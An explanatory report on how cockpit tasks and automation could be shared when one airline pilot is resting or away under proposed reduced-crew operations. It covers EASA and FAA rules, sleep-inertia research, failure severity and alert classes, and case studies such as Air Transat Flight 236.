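# Allocating tasks between an intelligent system and a pilot who is out of the seat, and what counts as flight-critical

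## Why a pilot leaves the controls, and what the rules require then

Large airliners fly with at least two pilots, but on a long flight they seldom both stay in their seats throughout. One leaves to use the toilet or sleep while the other flies with the help of the autopilot. Some manufacturers want to make these sleep breaks longer and more regular, with one pilot alone at the controls for two hours or more of the cruise. How much an onboard system may do in that time, and what should bring the absent pilot back, depend first on why the pilot left and how far away help is.

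A twin-engined airliner is three hours into an ocean crossing. The first officer has gone to the toilet, and the captain is alone with the autopilot holding altitude. A chime sounds, and the display shows a message about low fluid in one hydraulic system. The captain has to watch the flight path, work through the checklist, judge whether the planned destination still makes sense and perhaps arrange a diversion with air traffic control. The first officer will be back in a few minutes. If she were asleep in a bunk instead, the captain would also have to decide whether to wake her. If a third pilot had already taken her seat, the captain would have little reason to consider waking her.

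Airlines divide cockpit work between a pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path by hand or through the autopilot, and a pilot monitoring, who checks the pilot flying, handles the radio and reads the checklists. A captain may take either role. In cruise the automation does most of the steering. The flight management system stores the route and calculates speeds, times and fuel along it, while the autopilot follows that route and holds the altitude.

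*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) sorts the crew's tasks into four groups: coordinating the flight, managing the aircraft's movement, managing its path and managing contingencies. During cruise, current automation handles much of the movement and path management, but someone still has to answer the controller, assess a line of storms or choose an alternate airport. When one pilot leaves, the other has to do all of this without a colleague's cross-check.

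### Kinds of absence

A toilet break is the shortest and most ordinary absence. Crews may also use controlled rest, a nap in the cockpit seat, to counter unexpected fatigue. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits the nap to 45 minutes. The commander should then wait another 20 minutes before entrusting the aircraft to the pilot who slept, because people think and react poorly just after waking (sleep inertia). Only one pilot is working during controlled rest, although both are in their seats.

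Flights too long for a crew of two carry a third or fourth pilot. When one pilot goes to rest, another takes the seat, so two pilots remain at the controls.

Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), pilots would still take long rests, but no replacement pilot would take over the empty seat. During cruise one pilot would fly alone while the other slept, most likely outside the cockpit. Both would be in their seats for take-off and landing. Rutten and colleagues expect each solo segment to last 120 to 150 minutes. In the simulator trials behind their report, the 150 minutes ran from when the resting pilot left until they returned, and included waking, recovery and a briefing, so the pilot had less than 150 minutes to sleep. Manufacturers told the researchers that a segment could begin only if the automatic flight controls were on, there was no failure that would force the crew to end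 it, and no weather or airspace problems were expected.

*Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025) defines single-pilot operations (SiPO) as flights on which one pilot carries out every phase with no second pilot in the aircraft. Evidence about eMCO applies only partly to SiPO, because SiPO has no second pilot to call back to the controls.

| Kind of absence | Where the other pilot is | Duration | Working pilots at the controls |
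|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet break | Near the cockpit | Minutes | One |
| Controlled rest | Asleep in the cockpit seat | Up to 45 minutes, then 20 of recovery | One |
| Rest on a flight with extra crew | In a bunk or cabin seat | Varies with the flight | Two |
| eMCO | Resting, probably outside the cockpit | 120 to 150 minutes per segment | One |
| SiPO | Not on board | The whole flight | One |

Pilots therefore already fly alone for a while, as Rutten and colleagues point out, but eMCO would make these periods longer. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, which is about as long as one eMCO segment. The lone pilot would have to keep the lap belt fastened and could not leave. If the need became too urgent to wait, the researchers would treat that pilot as incapacitated, and a colleague who had only just woken up would have to take over.

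### The rules on leaving the seat

European law requires two pilots on duty at their stations for commercial air transport in every turbojet, and in any other aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking on the subject. Only smaller turboprops may fly with a single pilot at night or under instrument flight rules.

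CAT.OP.MPA.210, in the EU's Air Operations Regulation, sets the detailed rules for leaving the seat. Both pilots must be at their stations for take-off and landing. At other times, a pilot may leave for duties connected with the flight or for physiological needs if a suitably qualified pilot stays at the controls. The same rule permits controlled rest when workload allows, but an airline may not count the nap as rest under the duty-time limits or use it to justify a longer duty day. None of these permissions covers a planned two-hour sleep in a bunk with the pilot's seat left empty.

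American rules are similar. Federal regulations for airlines (14 CFR Part 121) set the minimum crew at two pilots. Section 121.543 lets a required pilot leave the station en route for operational duties, for physiological needs, or for rest if a qualified pilot provides relief. Rest during eMCO would not meet the relief condition.

Section 121.333 requires a US airline pilot left alone at the controls above flight level 410 (roughly 41,000 feet) to put on and use an oxygen mask until the other pilot returns. A pilot who lost cabin pressure at that height would have only seconds to act. The threshold used to be 25,000 feet, and older descriptions of the rule still give that figure. Many flights now cruise too low for the rule to apply. European oxygen rules depend on cabin air pressure rather than on whether the other pilot is seated.

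Outside the airlines, US regulators have recently become stricter about single-pilot jets. *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced it would stop issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Citation business jets certified for two. The FAA had found widespread breaches of the exemption conditions. It also estimated that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of other Citations flown by one pilot. This comparison bears on the risk of flying a jet with one pilot when it was certified for two. It cannot measure the value of a second pilot, because both groups are single-pilot flights. The estimate also relies on assumptions the FAA had to make about how many pilots were on board.

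### From the manufacturers' request to a task on hold

Travel Tomorrow reported that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of eMCO on large aeroplanes, and that service could begin as early as 2027 or 2028. EASA responded with research and a rulemaking task, RMT.0739, whose terms of reference date from December 2023.

Under those terms, only aircraft certified as eMCO-capable could fly this way, with design features to cut workload, manage failures and detect an incapacitated pilot. The crew had to be able to return to two-pilot operation at any time, except after an incapacitation. Airlines would need a stronger operational control centre on the ground, mental health screening and support for pilots, and a solution to the toilet problem. Overall, the new operation had to meet an equivalent level of safety, meaning that it was at least as safe as flying with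 today's two-pilot crew.

In January 2025, before the research was finished, EASA postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 and turned its attention to what it calls the smart cockpit (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The term covers equipment that would reduce workload, support decisions and monitor the crew's performance and alertness. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* also lists autonomous safety backups and awareness of security threats. EASA wanted such equipment proven in service with two pilots before anyone proposed removing one of them. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) traces this position to the agency's January 2025 safety plan.

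In a June 2025 research report for EASA, Rutten and colleagues at the Dutch and German aerospace centres concluded that equivalent safety between eMCO and normal crews "can currently not be demonstrated". They named cross-checking, sleep inertia and detecting incapacitation as the main difficulties.

EASA says on its project page that the conclusion takes the current cockpit design as its reference and holds within the limits of the research. The researchers did not have all the designs and procedures that the industry had in mind. For instance, manufacturers had supplied no details of the systems meant to support briefings between the pilots, so the team could not estimate how well they would work. Because the finding reflects a lack of proof, a better cockpit might still pass. Whoever wants the change has to show equivalence, and nobody has done so yet.

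The 2030 date is no longer a useful guide either. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists RMT.0739 among nine actions on hold and gives no new date for it. The task now concerns a regulatory framework for "the safe deployment of advanced flight deck technologies (smart cockpits)", and its title no longer mentions reduced crews.

Work on the technology continues elsewhere in the plan, where a separate task, RMT.0742, is to produce requirements for trustworthy artificial intelligence in aviation, with the first decisions due in 2027. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes developers showing decision-support tools for pilots at an EASA conference in Cologne in September 2026. An intelligent system could therefore reach the cockpit well before any rule lets a pilot leave it for longer than is allowed now. In that case it would serve two-pilot crews,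 including during the toilet breaks and controlled rest that are already legal. Projects aimed at more autonomy may take longer. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects that Airbus's DragonFly, an advanced automation project, may stay at the research stage for some years.

### The dispute between manufacturers and pilots

Airbus presents the idea as a way to organise rest, and has said its new technology could let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase". Rutten and colleagues report that manufacturers argue cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, and that better systems, procedures and training can make up for the absence of the second. The manufacturers also see eMCO as a possible step towards SiPO, which does not reassure the pilots' associations.

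More rest may benefit pilots, since each segment gives somebody a chance to sleep. Rutten and colleagues could not tell from their evidence whether crews would end up less tired. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which speaks for pilots' associations in Europe, however, argues in its 2021 position paper, *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, that a pilot left alone at the controls tires faster and is more likely to fall asleep unintentionally. The paper refers to extensive research on this point but cites none.

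Any savings from eMCO depend on duty limits. If two pilots could legally cover a flight that now needs three, an airline would save a salary, and ECA regards this as the real purpose of the concept. Rouwhorst also notes that eMCO may allow longer flights with a crew of two. But Rutten and colleagues assumed in their impact analysis that the limits would not change, so they expected no such savings, only the cost of new systems, procedures and training. The commercial case therefore depends on a change to the duty rules that they did not examine. ECA contends that the limits would have to become tighter to protect the lone pilot, which would reduce the savings.

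ECA also points to emergencies in which technology failed or fell short and a crew saved the aircraft, including Qantas flight 32 and US Airways flight 1549. These are good evidence for the value of having two pilots. But both emergencies began soon after take-off, when eMCO would still have two pilots at the controls, so they are stronger evidence against SiPO than against eMCO.

In North America, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) runs a joint campaign with ECA and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA). The campaign's principle, as Francis (2025) states in *RCO Update*, is that the flight deck should always have at least two pilots who are qualified, properly trained and rested. Read literally, that is stricter than the present rules, which let a pilot leave to use the toilet. But the campaign opposes the planned removal of a pilot. AVweb's *ALPA Renews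 Push for Mandatory ADS-B In* reported in October 2026 that ALPA would continue to oppose single-pilot airline flights.

None of these associations rejects new cockpit technology as such, and ECA's strongest argument accepts it. ECA argues that if the systems are good enough to support one pilot alone, they should be installed for two pilots to make flying safer still. The regulatory test does not cover this option, because it compares one pilot with new equipment to two pilots with today's equipment. A manufacturer could pass the test and still offer less safety than the same equipment would give a full crew.

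## How soon an absent pilot can be of use

A pilot who leaves the seat may be able to help again within a minute or may need more than half an hour. The captain dealing with the hydraulic message needs to know how long it will be before the first officer can do her job competently, which depends only partly on how far she is from the cockpit.

Once the captain decides to call, the absent pilot has to hear the call, wake up if asleep, reach the cockpit, recover from any sleep and learn what has happened. Some of these steps can overlap. Rutten and colleagues suggest that a pilot who is still recovering could look through the aircraft's status pages, the weather and the navigation log before the briefing begins.

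### In the toilet, in the seat and in a bunk

A pilot in the toilet is awake but may not be able to come at once. Van Drongelen, Karwal and Simons (2024), in *Report on solutions in relation to breaks due to physiological needs*, estimate that a complete visit takes 5 to 20 minutes, depending on its purpose. Pilots often share the toilet with passengers, and one reported waiting more than ten minutes for it. Another had stomach trouble during a descent, and the first officer had to fly a holding pattern until he got back. In a few reported cases, crew members collapsed on the way to or from the toilet, so a pilot could become incapacitated during even a short absence.

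A pilot napping in the cockpit seat is already in position and easy to wake, but EASA still recommends 20 minutes of recovery. A pilot in a bunk must also get up and walk to the cockpit. The bunk gives better rest. *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* (van Drongelen, Marsman and colleagues, 2024) found that pilots can sleep long enough on board if they can lie nearly flat. But better sleep may also be deeper, which tends to make waking harder.

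| Where the pilot is | Hearing the call and waking | Reaching the seat | Recovering from sleep | Briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet | Already awake | Whatever remains of a 5- to 20-minute visit | None needed | Short update |
| Cockpit seat, napping | Captain can wake the pilot directly | Already there | 20 minutes under EASA guidance | Short briefing |
| Bunk | Call must reach the rest area | Get up and walk | Up to 35 minutes in most studies | Longer, after up to two and a half hours away |

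### How sleep inertia fades

Sleep inertia is the longest item in the table. *Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023), a review for EASA, covered 70 studies, 45 of which measured how long it lasted. Most found that it ended within 35 minutes, and some found no sleep inertia.

The 35-minute figure is approximate. In three studies of daytime naps, researchers tested people about 5 minutes after waking and not again until about 35 minutes, so they could tell only that people recovered at some point between the two tests. Other studies found longer effects. In one, people still reacted slowly 47 minutes after a half-hour nap that ended at 4 a.m. In another, people who were chronically short of sleep needed more than 70 minutes to recover.

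The impairment is greatest at waking and fades quickly at first, then more slowly. Four studies described this with an exponential curve:

I(t) = I₀ × e^(−t/τ)

Here I₀ is the impairment at waking, t is the number of minutes since then, and τ is the time in which about 63% of the impairment disappears. Two of the studies calculated τ from test performance, one getting 18 minutes for a memory task and the other 70 minutes for adding numbers. With the shorter value, about 33% of the impairment remains after the 20 minutes in EASA's guidance, and 14% after 35 minutes. With the longer value, 75% and 61% remain. The longer value may be too high, since other studies that used arithmetic found faster recovery. Both values come from people waking after a full night's sleep, so they are only a rough guide to naps.

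Sleep loss makes the impairment at waking worse but does not seem to change how fast it fades. A tired pilot therefore starts from a lower point and takes longer to get back to normal. If τ is 18 minutes, doubling the initial impairment adds about 12 minutes to the recovery.

Impairment after waking also depends on the length and timing of the sleep. Naps of 20 minutes or less usually left little impairment, while naps of 30 minutes or more often left some. Impairment tended to be worst after waking at around 4 or 5 a.m. Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon (2024), in *Sleep Inertia in Aviation*, also report large differences between individuals and between mental functions. A sleep long enough to restore a pilot is also long enough to leave that pilot groggy, which complicates planning rest on a long flight. In 14 of 21 studies in the EASA review, people who had napped performed worse just after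 waking than people who had stayed awake. Of the 12 studies that looked for a later benefit, 10 found one.

### What a newly woken pilot can do

People can often act soon after waking, but they may not act well. In driving-simulator studies by Wörle and colleagues, reviewed by Fischer and colleagues, participants slept for 15 to 20 minutes while an automated car drove. After waking, they all took back control within 15 seconds, but for the next 3 to 5 minutes they strayed from their position in the lane by as much as 0.25 metres. An earlier study in the same simulator found a deviation of 0.05 metres in drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%.

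Judgement may suffer more than well-practised skills. Horne and Moseley gave army reservists a planning exercise in which enemy snipers attacked their platoon. One group began at about 3 a.m., six minutes after waking from three hours' sleep. The other had slept for seven and a half hours and been awake for over an hour. The newly woken officers recognised threats and organised a plan as well as the others did, but they were worse at using their resources and picking out the information that mattered. Eight of the ten failed the exercise, compared with three of the ten rested officers. When the situation changed halfway through, four of the newly woken officers could not cope, while all the rested officers could. Short sleep and the hour of the night contributed to this result, so it does not measure sleep inertia alone, but a pilot called from a bunk at night could easily face the same combination.

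The captain also can't rely on asking the first officer how she feels. Thirty studies in the review compared people's ratings of themselves with their test results. People rated themselves worse than they performed in 11 studies and better than they performed in 12. In nine of those 12, the self-ratings showed no effect. A captain should believe a first officer who says she is not ready, but "I'm fine" is weak evidence that she is ready.

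Caffeine reduced sleep inertia in all five studies that tested it, although caffeine gum chewed on waking took 6 to 12 minutes to work. Bright light and loud noise also showed promise. None of the studies tested these measures in an aircraft. A groggy pilot in an emergency may not think to use them, so Fischer and colleagues suggest that lights and sounds could come on automatically when the pilot wakes.

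### The A320 experiment

Laboratory tests cannot show how a whole crew would cope. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) put five crews of two professional pilots in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. At 6 a.m. they began a simulated flight from Munich to Cape Verde, and half an hour later the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit seat while the captain flew alone.

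Air traffic control told three crews after 67 minutes that their destination airport had closed. The rules in their briefing then required the captain to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the planned 150 minutes, with the last 20 for recovery. They faced the same closure and fire about 40 minutes later, when sleep inertia should have passed.

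In the experiment, crews with a newly woken first officer carried out the urgent actions against the fire about as quickly as the other crews. They pushed the fire button after 1.0 minute on average, against 0.9 for the others, and released the second dose of extinguishing agent after 2.0 minutes, against 1.8. They took 6.1 minutes to clear the fire warning, against 2.3, mostly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but the researchers do not consider that step time-critical. Sleep recordings worked for two of the three woken first officers and showed that those two had been awake for only about four minutes when the fire began.

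These times are less reassuring than they look because they are for the whole crew, not the woken pilot alone. One of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act. His captain did both jobs and checked his own actions as best he could, which took more effort. One captain said he deliberately slowed down after the airport closed to let his colleague wake up properly. Crews also found it hard to work as a team again.

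The researchers designed the weather so that no diversion airport was clearly the best, but five crews were too few for them to analyse the decisions, so judgement remained untested. They also state that sleep inertia generally affects speed less than accuracy. In the earlier EASA review, however, speed suffered at least as much as accuracy in 20 of 21 studies.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. The captains were also reluctant to wake the first officer, even though they quickly recognised that the airport closure required it. One pilot suggested that after a long spell alone, a tired captain might be a bigger problem in an emergency than a first officer who had just woken up.

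The researchers hoped to have ten crews each fly both versions, but they recruited only five in ten months, so they ran no statistical tests. No crew flew the route with both pilots awake throughout, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of flying alone from that of a short night and an early start. Captains also went without the coffee and snacks they would normally use to stay alert. The first officers, however, woke from light sleep in the morning, so their sleep inertia was probably milder than it would be in the middle of the night.

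Airlines' experience of waking pilots from bunks on long flights does not fill the gap in the evidence. *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) points out that those pilots have plenty of time to wake up while two others are at the controls. The fatigue review by van Drongelen and colleagues reached the same conclusion, and found no adequate study of long periods alone in the cockpit. Simons worked on both publications, so they are not independent assessments.

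### What 35 minutes does to a diversion

An aircraft flying at 480 knots over the ground covers 280 nautical miles in 35 minutes (480 × 35/60). Suppose a failure over the ocean forces the flight to divert, and the suitable airports are 300 nautical miles behind and 700 ahead. If the captain turns back at once, the aircraft can reach the nearer one in about 38 minutes, ignoring wind and the time taken to turn, descend and land.

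If the captain instead flies on until the first officer has recovered, the first airport will be 580 miles behind and the second 420 miles ahead. The second will then be the better choice, but the aircraft won't reach it until about 87 minutes after the failure. The second airport becomes the closer one 25 minutes after the failure. If the first officer recovered in 20 minutes, the first airport would still be slightly closer, but turning back would take far longer than it would have at the start.

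The captain can avoid this delay by turning back immediately, but then makes the most important decision of the flight alone. The descent would also begin before the first officer had fully recovered. The crew can make part of the decision together before the first officer goes to sleep. After simulator trials with an A350, Rutten and colleagues recommended that the briefing before a rest period cover possible diversion airports and their weather in detail. In other emergencies, such as a loss of cabin pressure, the captain has no time to wait for the first officer.

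### When the lone pilot needs the toilet

The discussion so far has assumed that the pilot at the controls can stay there. In a survey of European pilots by van Drongelen and colleagues, the 6,092 answers averaged just over two hours between toilet breaks. Many pilots could wait longer if they had to, and the researchers expect that most healthy pilots can last two to three hours if they go beforehand. But individuals differ widely, and an upset stomach or unexpected menstrual bleeding can force an earlier break. Simons and colleagues add that caffeine can bring on an urgent need sooner, which is a drawback because coffee is also a common way to stay awake.

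Studies have linked a strong urge to urinate with slower reactions and poorer working memory and attention. One pilot in the survey described how hard it was to concentrate while alone in the cockpit and needing the toilet. Van Drongelen and colleagues rejected nappies and urine bags for airline pilots as distracting, unhygienic and unacceptable to the profession. The US Air Force lost two F-16 fighters when unfastened lap belts interfered with the control sticks while the pilots were using urine bags. The researchers do not think this could happen in an airliner, where the cockpit is much larger.

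The researchers heard the plans of two manufacturers, which they did not name. One would put a toilet inside the cockpit. A pilot using it could not see the instruments or talk to air traffic control. The other pilot could stay asleep, but no pilot would be at the controls for a few minutes. AVweb's *Airbus Proposes Flight Deck Potty For Single-Pilot Ops* reports a similar idea, a toilet behind the captain's seat, which it attributes to Airbus, citing ALPA. Pilots' unions called the result "no-pilot ops".

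The other manufacturer would keep the lone pilot in the seat at all times. A pilot who could not stay seated until the end of the segment would wake the colleague and wait for the sleep inertia to pass. EASA's recovery period is 20 minutes, a long wait for someone with an urgent need. A pilot who could not wait would count as incapacitated, which would also end the colleague's rest.

The European rule on leaving the seat depends on the remaining pilot being qualified, but a qualified pilot may not stay fit to fly. Under eMCO, the only pilot in the seat might be exhausted, distracted by a full bladder or barely awake. The survey suggests that the need for a toilet break would cause such moments fairly often, whereas a rule that assumes one fit pilot is always seated would treat them as rare failures. Shorter segments, which most pilots in the A320 experiment wanted, would help but would leave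 less time to sleep. If the segments stay long, the aircraft systems will have to keep the flight safe without a fully fit pilot for as long as the colleague needs to recover.

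## What counts as flight-critical

Aviation has no single definition of "flight-critical". Engineers who certify aircraft rank failures by how severe their effects could be, designers of cockpit alerts rank conditions by how soon the crew must respond, and pilots learn an order in which to do their work. An event can rank high in one of these senses and low in another, and all three assume that the pilots are in their seats. The captain alone over the ocean has a message about low hydraulic fluid, and the first officer may need half an hour to recover from sleep. Whether to wake her, or to let a system act before either pilot agrees, seems to depend on whether the fault is flight-critical.

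### How badly a failure could end

Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer must work out what each system failure could do and show that the worst failures are rare enough. This requirement is numbered 25.1309 in both the American regulations (14 CFR) and the European certification specifications (CS-25). The FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) brought the two versions closer together, leaving mostly differences of wording. The FAA's advisory circular on how to comply, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets out five classes of failure.

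| Class | Effect on the flight | Effect on the crew | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None, though passengers may suffer inconvenience | No extra work | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Significantly more work or lower efficiency | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
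| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Too overloaded or distressed to work accurately or finish their tasks | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

These rates are averages over the life of every aircraft of a type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. At the highest acceptable rates, a major failure would happen about 900 times and a hazardous one about 9 times. The expected number of catastrophic failures would be 0.09, so there would probably be none. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated rate.

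Older documents use different terms. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) divided aircraft functions into non-essential, essential and critical. A function was critical if its failure would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely, and essential if its failure would significantly affect safety or the crew's ability to cope. These categories were based on the effects of a failure, not on the importance of a system's alerts. Ground-proximity warning could be non-essential because losing the equipment would not in itself create a serious hazard, even though the pilot may have only seconds to pull up when it sounds a warning.

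The captain's hydraulic fault also has a severity class, which the manufacturer's engineers chose years before the flight. The FAA lets a manufacturer assume, when classifying a failure, that pilots will limit its effects if they can recognise it and respond in time, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. The agency does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If the signs are clear and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can treat the crew's response as successful.

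The crew's workload is part of the definition of each class, so a failure's class can change when one pilot leaves the seat. A failure that gives two pilots significantly more work is major, but the same failure might overload a pilot who is alone, which would make it hazardous. Its acceptable rate would then fall from about 1 in 100,000 flight hours to 1 in 10 million, and the manufacturer would have to make it a hundred times rarer or take some of the work off the pilot. Averaging the solo hours with the rest of the flight would probably not satisfy the FAA, which expects a failure condition that occurs only in certain operations to meet its target during those operations.

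### Failures that raise no alert

A failure is latent if the aircraft neither detects nor reports it when it happens, so the crew cannot respond to it. For example, a backup pump might stop working without anyone knowing until the main pump failed too. The FAA acknowledged in its 2024 rule that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure plus one more failure could cause a catastrophe. EASA had adopted corresponding standards in January 2020.

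Manufacturers seeking approval for new aircraft types must now eliminate dangerous latent failures where practical and limit how long the others can stay hidden. One method the FAA accepts is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the hidden time at or below 1/1,000. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours. If the second failure happens once in a million hours, the dangerous combination happens once in a billion hours (1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000).

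A manufacturer can also comply by showing that the failure would not stay hidden for more than one flight. That limit suits maintenance planning but gives a lone pilot little protection. A part could fail soon after take-off, and the crew might not find out until six hours later, when one of them is asleep.

Some silent dangers involve no failed part. In satellite-navigation spoofing, someone transmits false signals that make an aircraft calculate the wrong position even though its receiver works as designed. The FAA's circular counts weather and the condition of navigation services as external events but excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. Spoofing may therefore have no severity class, even though it can take an aircraft off its route.

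### How soon the crew must respond

Cockpit alerts have their own rule, 25.1322. The FAA adopted the present version in November 2010, and EASA followed in June 2011. The rule sorts alerts into three ranks, which the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) quotes as follows. The colours and signals come from the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the guidance on the rule.

| Rank | Definition | Colour | Usual signal |
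|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | "For conditions that require immediate flightcrew awareness and immediate flightcrew response" | Red | At least two senses, such as a light and a sound |
| Caution | "For conditions that require immediate flightcrew awareness and subsequent flightcrew response" | Amber or yellow | At least two senses |
| Advisory | "For conditions that require flightcrew awareness and may require subsequent flightcrew response" | Any except red or green | Usually a message where pilots regularly look |

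A few warnings are so urgent that a general alarm would waste time. For windshear or nearby terrain, the aircraft should give a distinctive sound or spoken message and a visual alert directly in front of each pilot, so neither has to look elsewhere to learn what is wrong.

If the captain's hydraulic message is a caution, the definition calls for a "subsequent" response but sets no deadline, so the response could be due in two minutes or two hours. The captain therefore cannot judge from the rank whether there is time to wait for the first officer. A higher rank also doesn't mean that an absent pilot can help more. Nobody can return from a bunk in time to respond to a windshear warning, though the captain may still need the first officer afterwards to deal with damage or plan a landing.

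When several alerts arrive together, the FAA expects the most time-critical warnings to come first, then other warnings, cautions and advisories. The crew should normally hear one alert at a time. A more urgent alert must interrupt a less urgent one if waiting would delay the crew's response. The system may repeat the interrupted alert later if the condition persists.

The system can also raise an alert's priority in some phases of flight. Designers may suppress an alert that would be distracting or unnecessary at that moment, such as one for a minor fault during take-off. They may also combine alerts that result from a single fault. If an engine failure also disables a generator and a hydraulic pump, one message about the engine can be more useful than three separate ones. The guidance allows an alert's priority to depend on the state of the aircraft, the phase of flight and the system configuration.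 It does not mention how many pilots are in their seats, although a designer could add that to the logic.

Suppression has to be accurate because unnecessary alerts also do harm. They include false alerts, which result from a fault in the alerting system, and nuisance alerts, which the system produces as designed but which are inappropriate in the circumstances. Both kinds distract pilots, add to their work and make errors more likely. If they are frequent, pilots may start to ignore real alerts.

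These problems get worse if an alert can wake a sleeping colleague. Suppose one rest period in 1,000 includes an emergency that needs both pilots, and an automatic recall system detects every emergency but raises a false alarm in one rest period in 100. In 1,000 rest periods, it would wake the pilot about 11 times, and only one call would be genuine. The other ten would take away sleep that the pilot needs for the landing, and crews might learn to respond slowly.

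### What changed after the 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air led a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The false reading also set off several alerts at once. According to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*, investigators said the pilots' confusion amid these alerts likely contributed to the crashes, although failings in the design and certification of MCAS played the largest part. Boeing had also made wrong assumptions about how pilots would react.

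The US Congress responded with an act in December 2020. From 27 December 2022, the U.S. Code's *Flight crew alerting* barred the FAA from approving a new airliner design unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to do first. Another provision of the act refers to the scientific consensus on realistic pilot response times. The FAA's 2024 circular carries out Congress's related instruction that manufacturers clearly document how long pilots take to respond to failures.

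Congress exempted the 737 MAX 10 from the new alerting standard in 2022 but required other safety improvements, according to Air Data News' *FAA to review Boeing 737 MAX 10 crew alerting system*. A December notice from the FAA (2025) describes these as a synthetic angle-of-attack system, which provides another source for that measurement, and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed alerts. The FAA had not yet approved the aircraft when it issued the notice. Starting one year after approval, newly built 737 MAXs of every version must have the improvements, and airlines have three years to fit them to existing ones.

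A way to silence a false stall warning would be especially useful to a pilot with no colleague to share the distraction. But these reforms concern pilots who are already in the cockpit. The captain can realistically respond within a few seconds or minutes, while the first officer in the bunk needs time to wake, walk to the cockpit and recover from sleep.

### Which task comes first

Pilots learn to aviate, navigate and communicate, in that order. They first keep the aircraft under control, then make sure it is heading somewhere safe, then talk to others. A captain with a hydraulic fault should check the flight path before answering a controller. The rule prevents distraction when every task seems urgent, but communication still matters. An aircraft that turns back over the ocean may cross other traffic, so the crew has to tell someone it is turning.

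Two pilots can do much of this work at the same time. Rutten and colleagues point out that a pilot alone has to do all three tasks. That pilot must do them one after another, so a long conversation with the airline's maintenance staff may delay a decision about where to go. The rule sets the order of the tasks but doesn't specify how much delay is too much.

The word "critical" also appears in the US sterile-cockpit rule, where it describes phases of flight: taxi, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. During these phases, pilots may not carry out unnecessary duties or hold unrelated conversations. European rules contain a similar restriction. An engine fire at 35,000 feet falls outside these phases, as would every solo segment under eMCO. The rule is meant to protect a busy crew from distraction, not to rank emergencies in cruise.

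### The fuel leak on Air Transat Flight 236

On 24 August 2001, an Airbus A330 flying from Toronto to Lisbon ran out of fuel over the Atlantic. The crew glided it to the Azores and landed without engine power, according to the official Portuguese accident report, GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004). Everyone on board survived.

SKYbrary's *A332, en-route, North Atlantic Ocean, 2001* traces the fuel leak in the right engine to a maintenance error before the flight. The leak started 3 hours and 46 minutes into the flight, according to the timeline in the FAA's *Airbus A330-243*. The crew began to divert 1 hour and 7 minutes later because fuel was running short, but they had still not recognised the leak.

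The cockpit display alerted the pilots to a fuel imbalance between the left and right tanks with an advisory, the lowest rank of alert. An imbalance is usually easy to correct by feeding the engines from the fuller side. According to the investigation's findings, reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-243 C-GITS, Friday 24 August 2001*, the pilots carried out the balancing procedure from memory, which sent fuel from the left tanks to the leak on the right. They therefore missed a note in the checklist that might have made them consider a leak. They had other signs of a large fuel loss but never carried out the leak procedure, and the investigators called this omission the key factor in the fuel exhaustion.

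The advisory was appropriate for an ordinary imbalance but far too low for the leak behind it. As FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew* reports, the investigators found that the aircraft gave no clear warning of a fuel leak. They wanted one whenever the fuel on board began to disagree with the fuel the engines had used. The calculation is simple:

missing fuel = fuel at departure − fuel used by the engines − fuel on board

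If a flight leaves with 46 tonnes of fuel and the engines have used 24, the tanks should hold 22. If they hold 16, 6 tonnes are missing. A computer can make this comparison continuously, whereas a pilot has to remember to do it.

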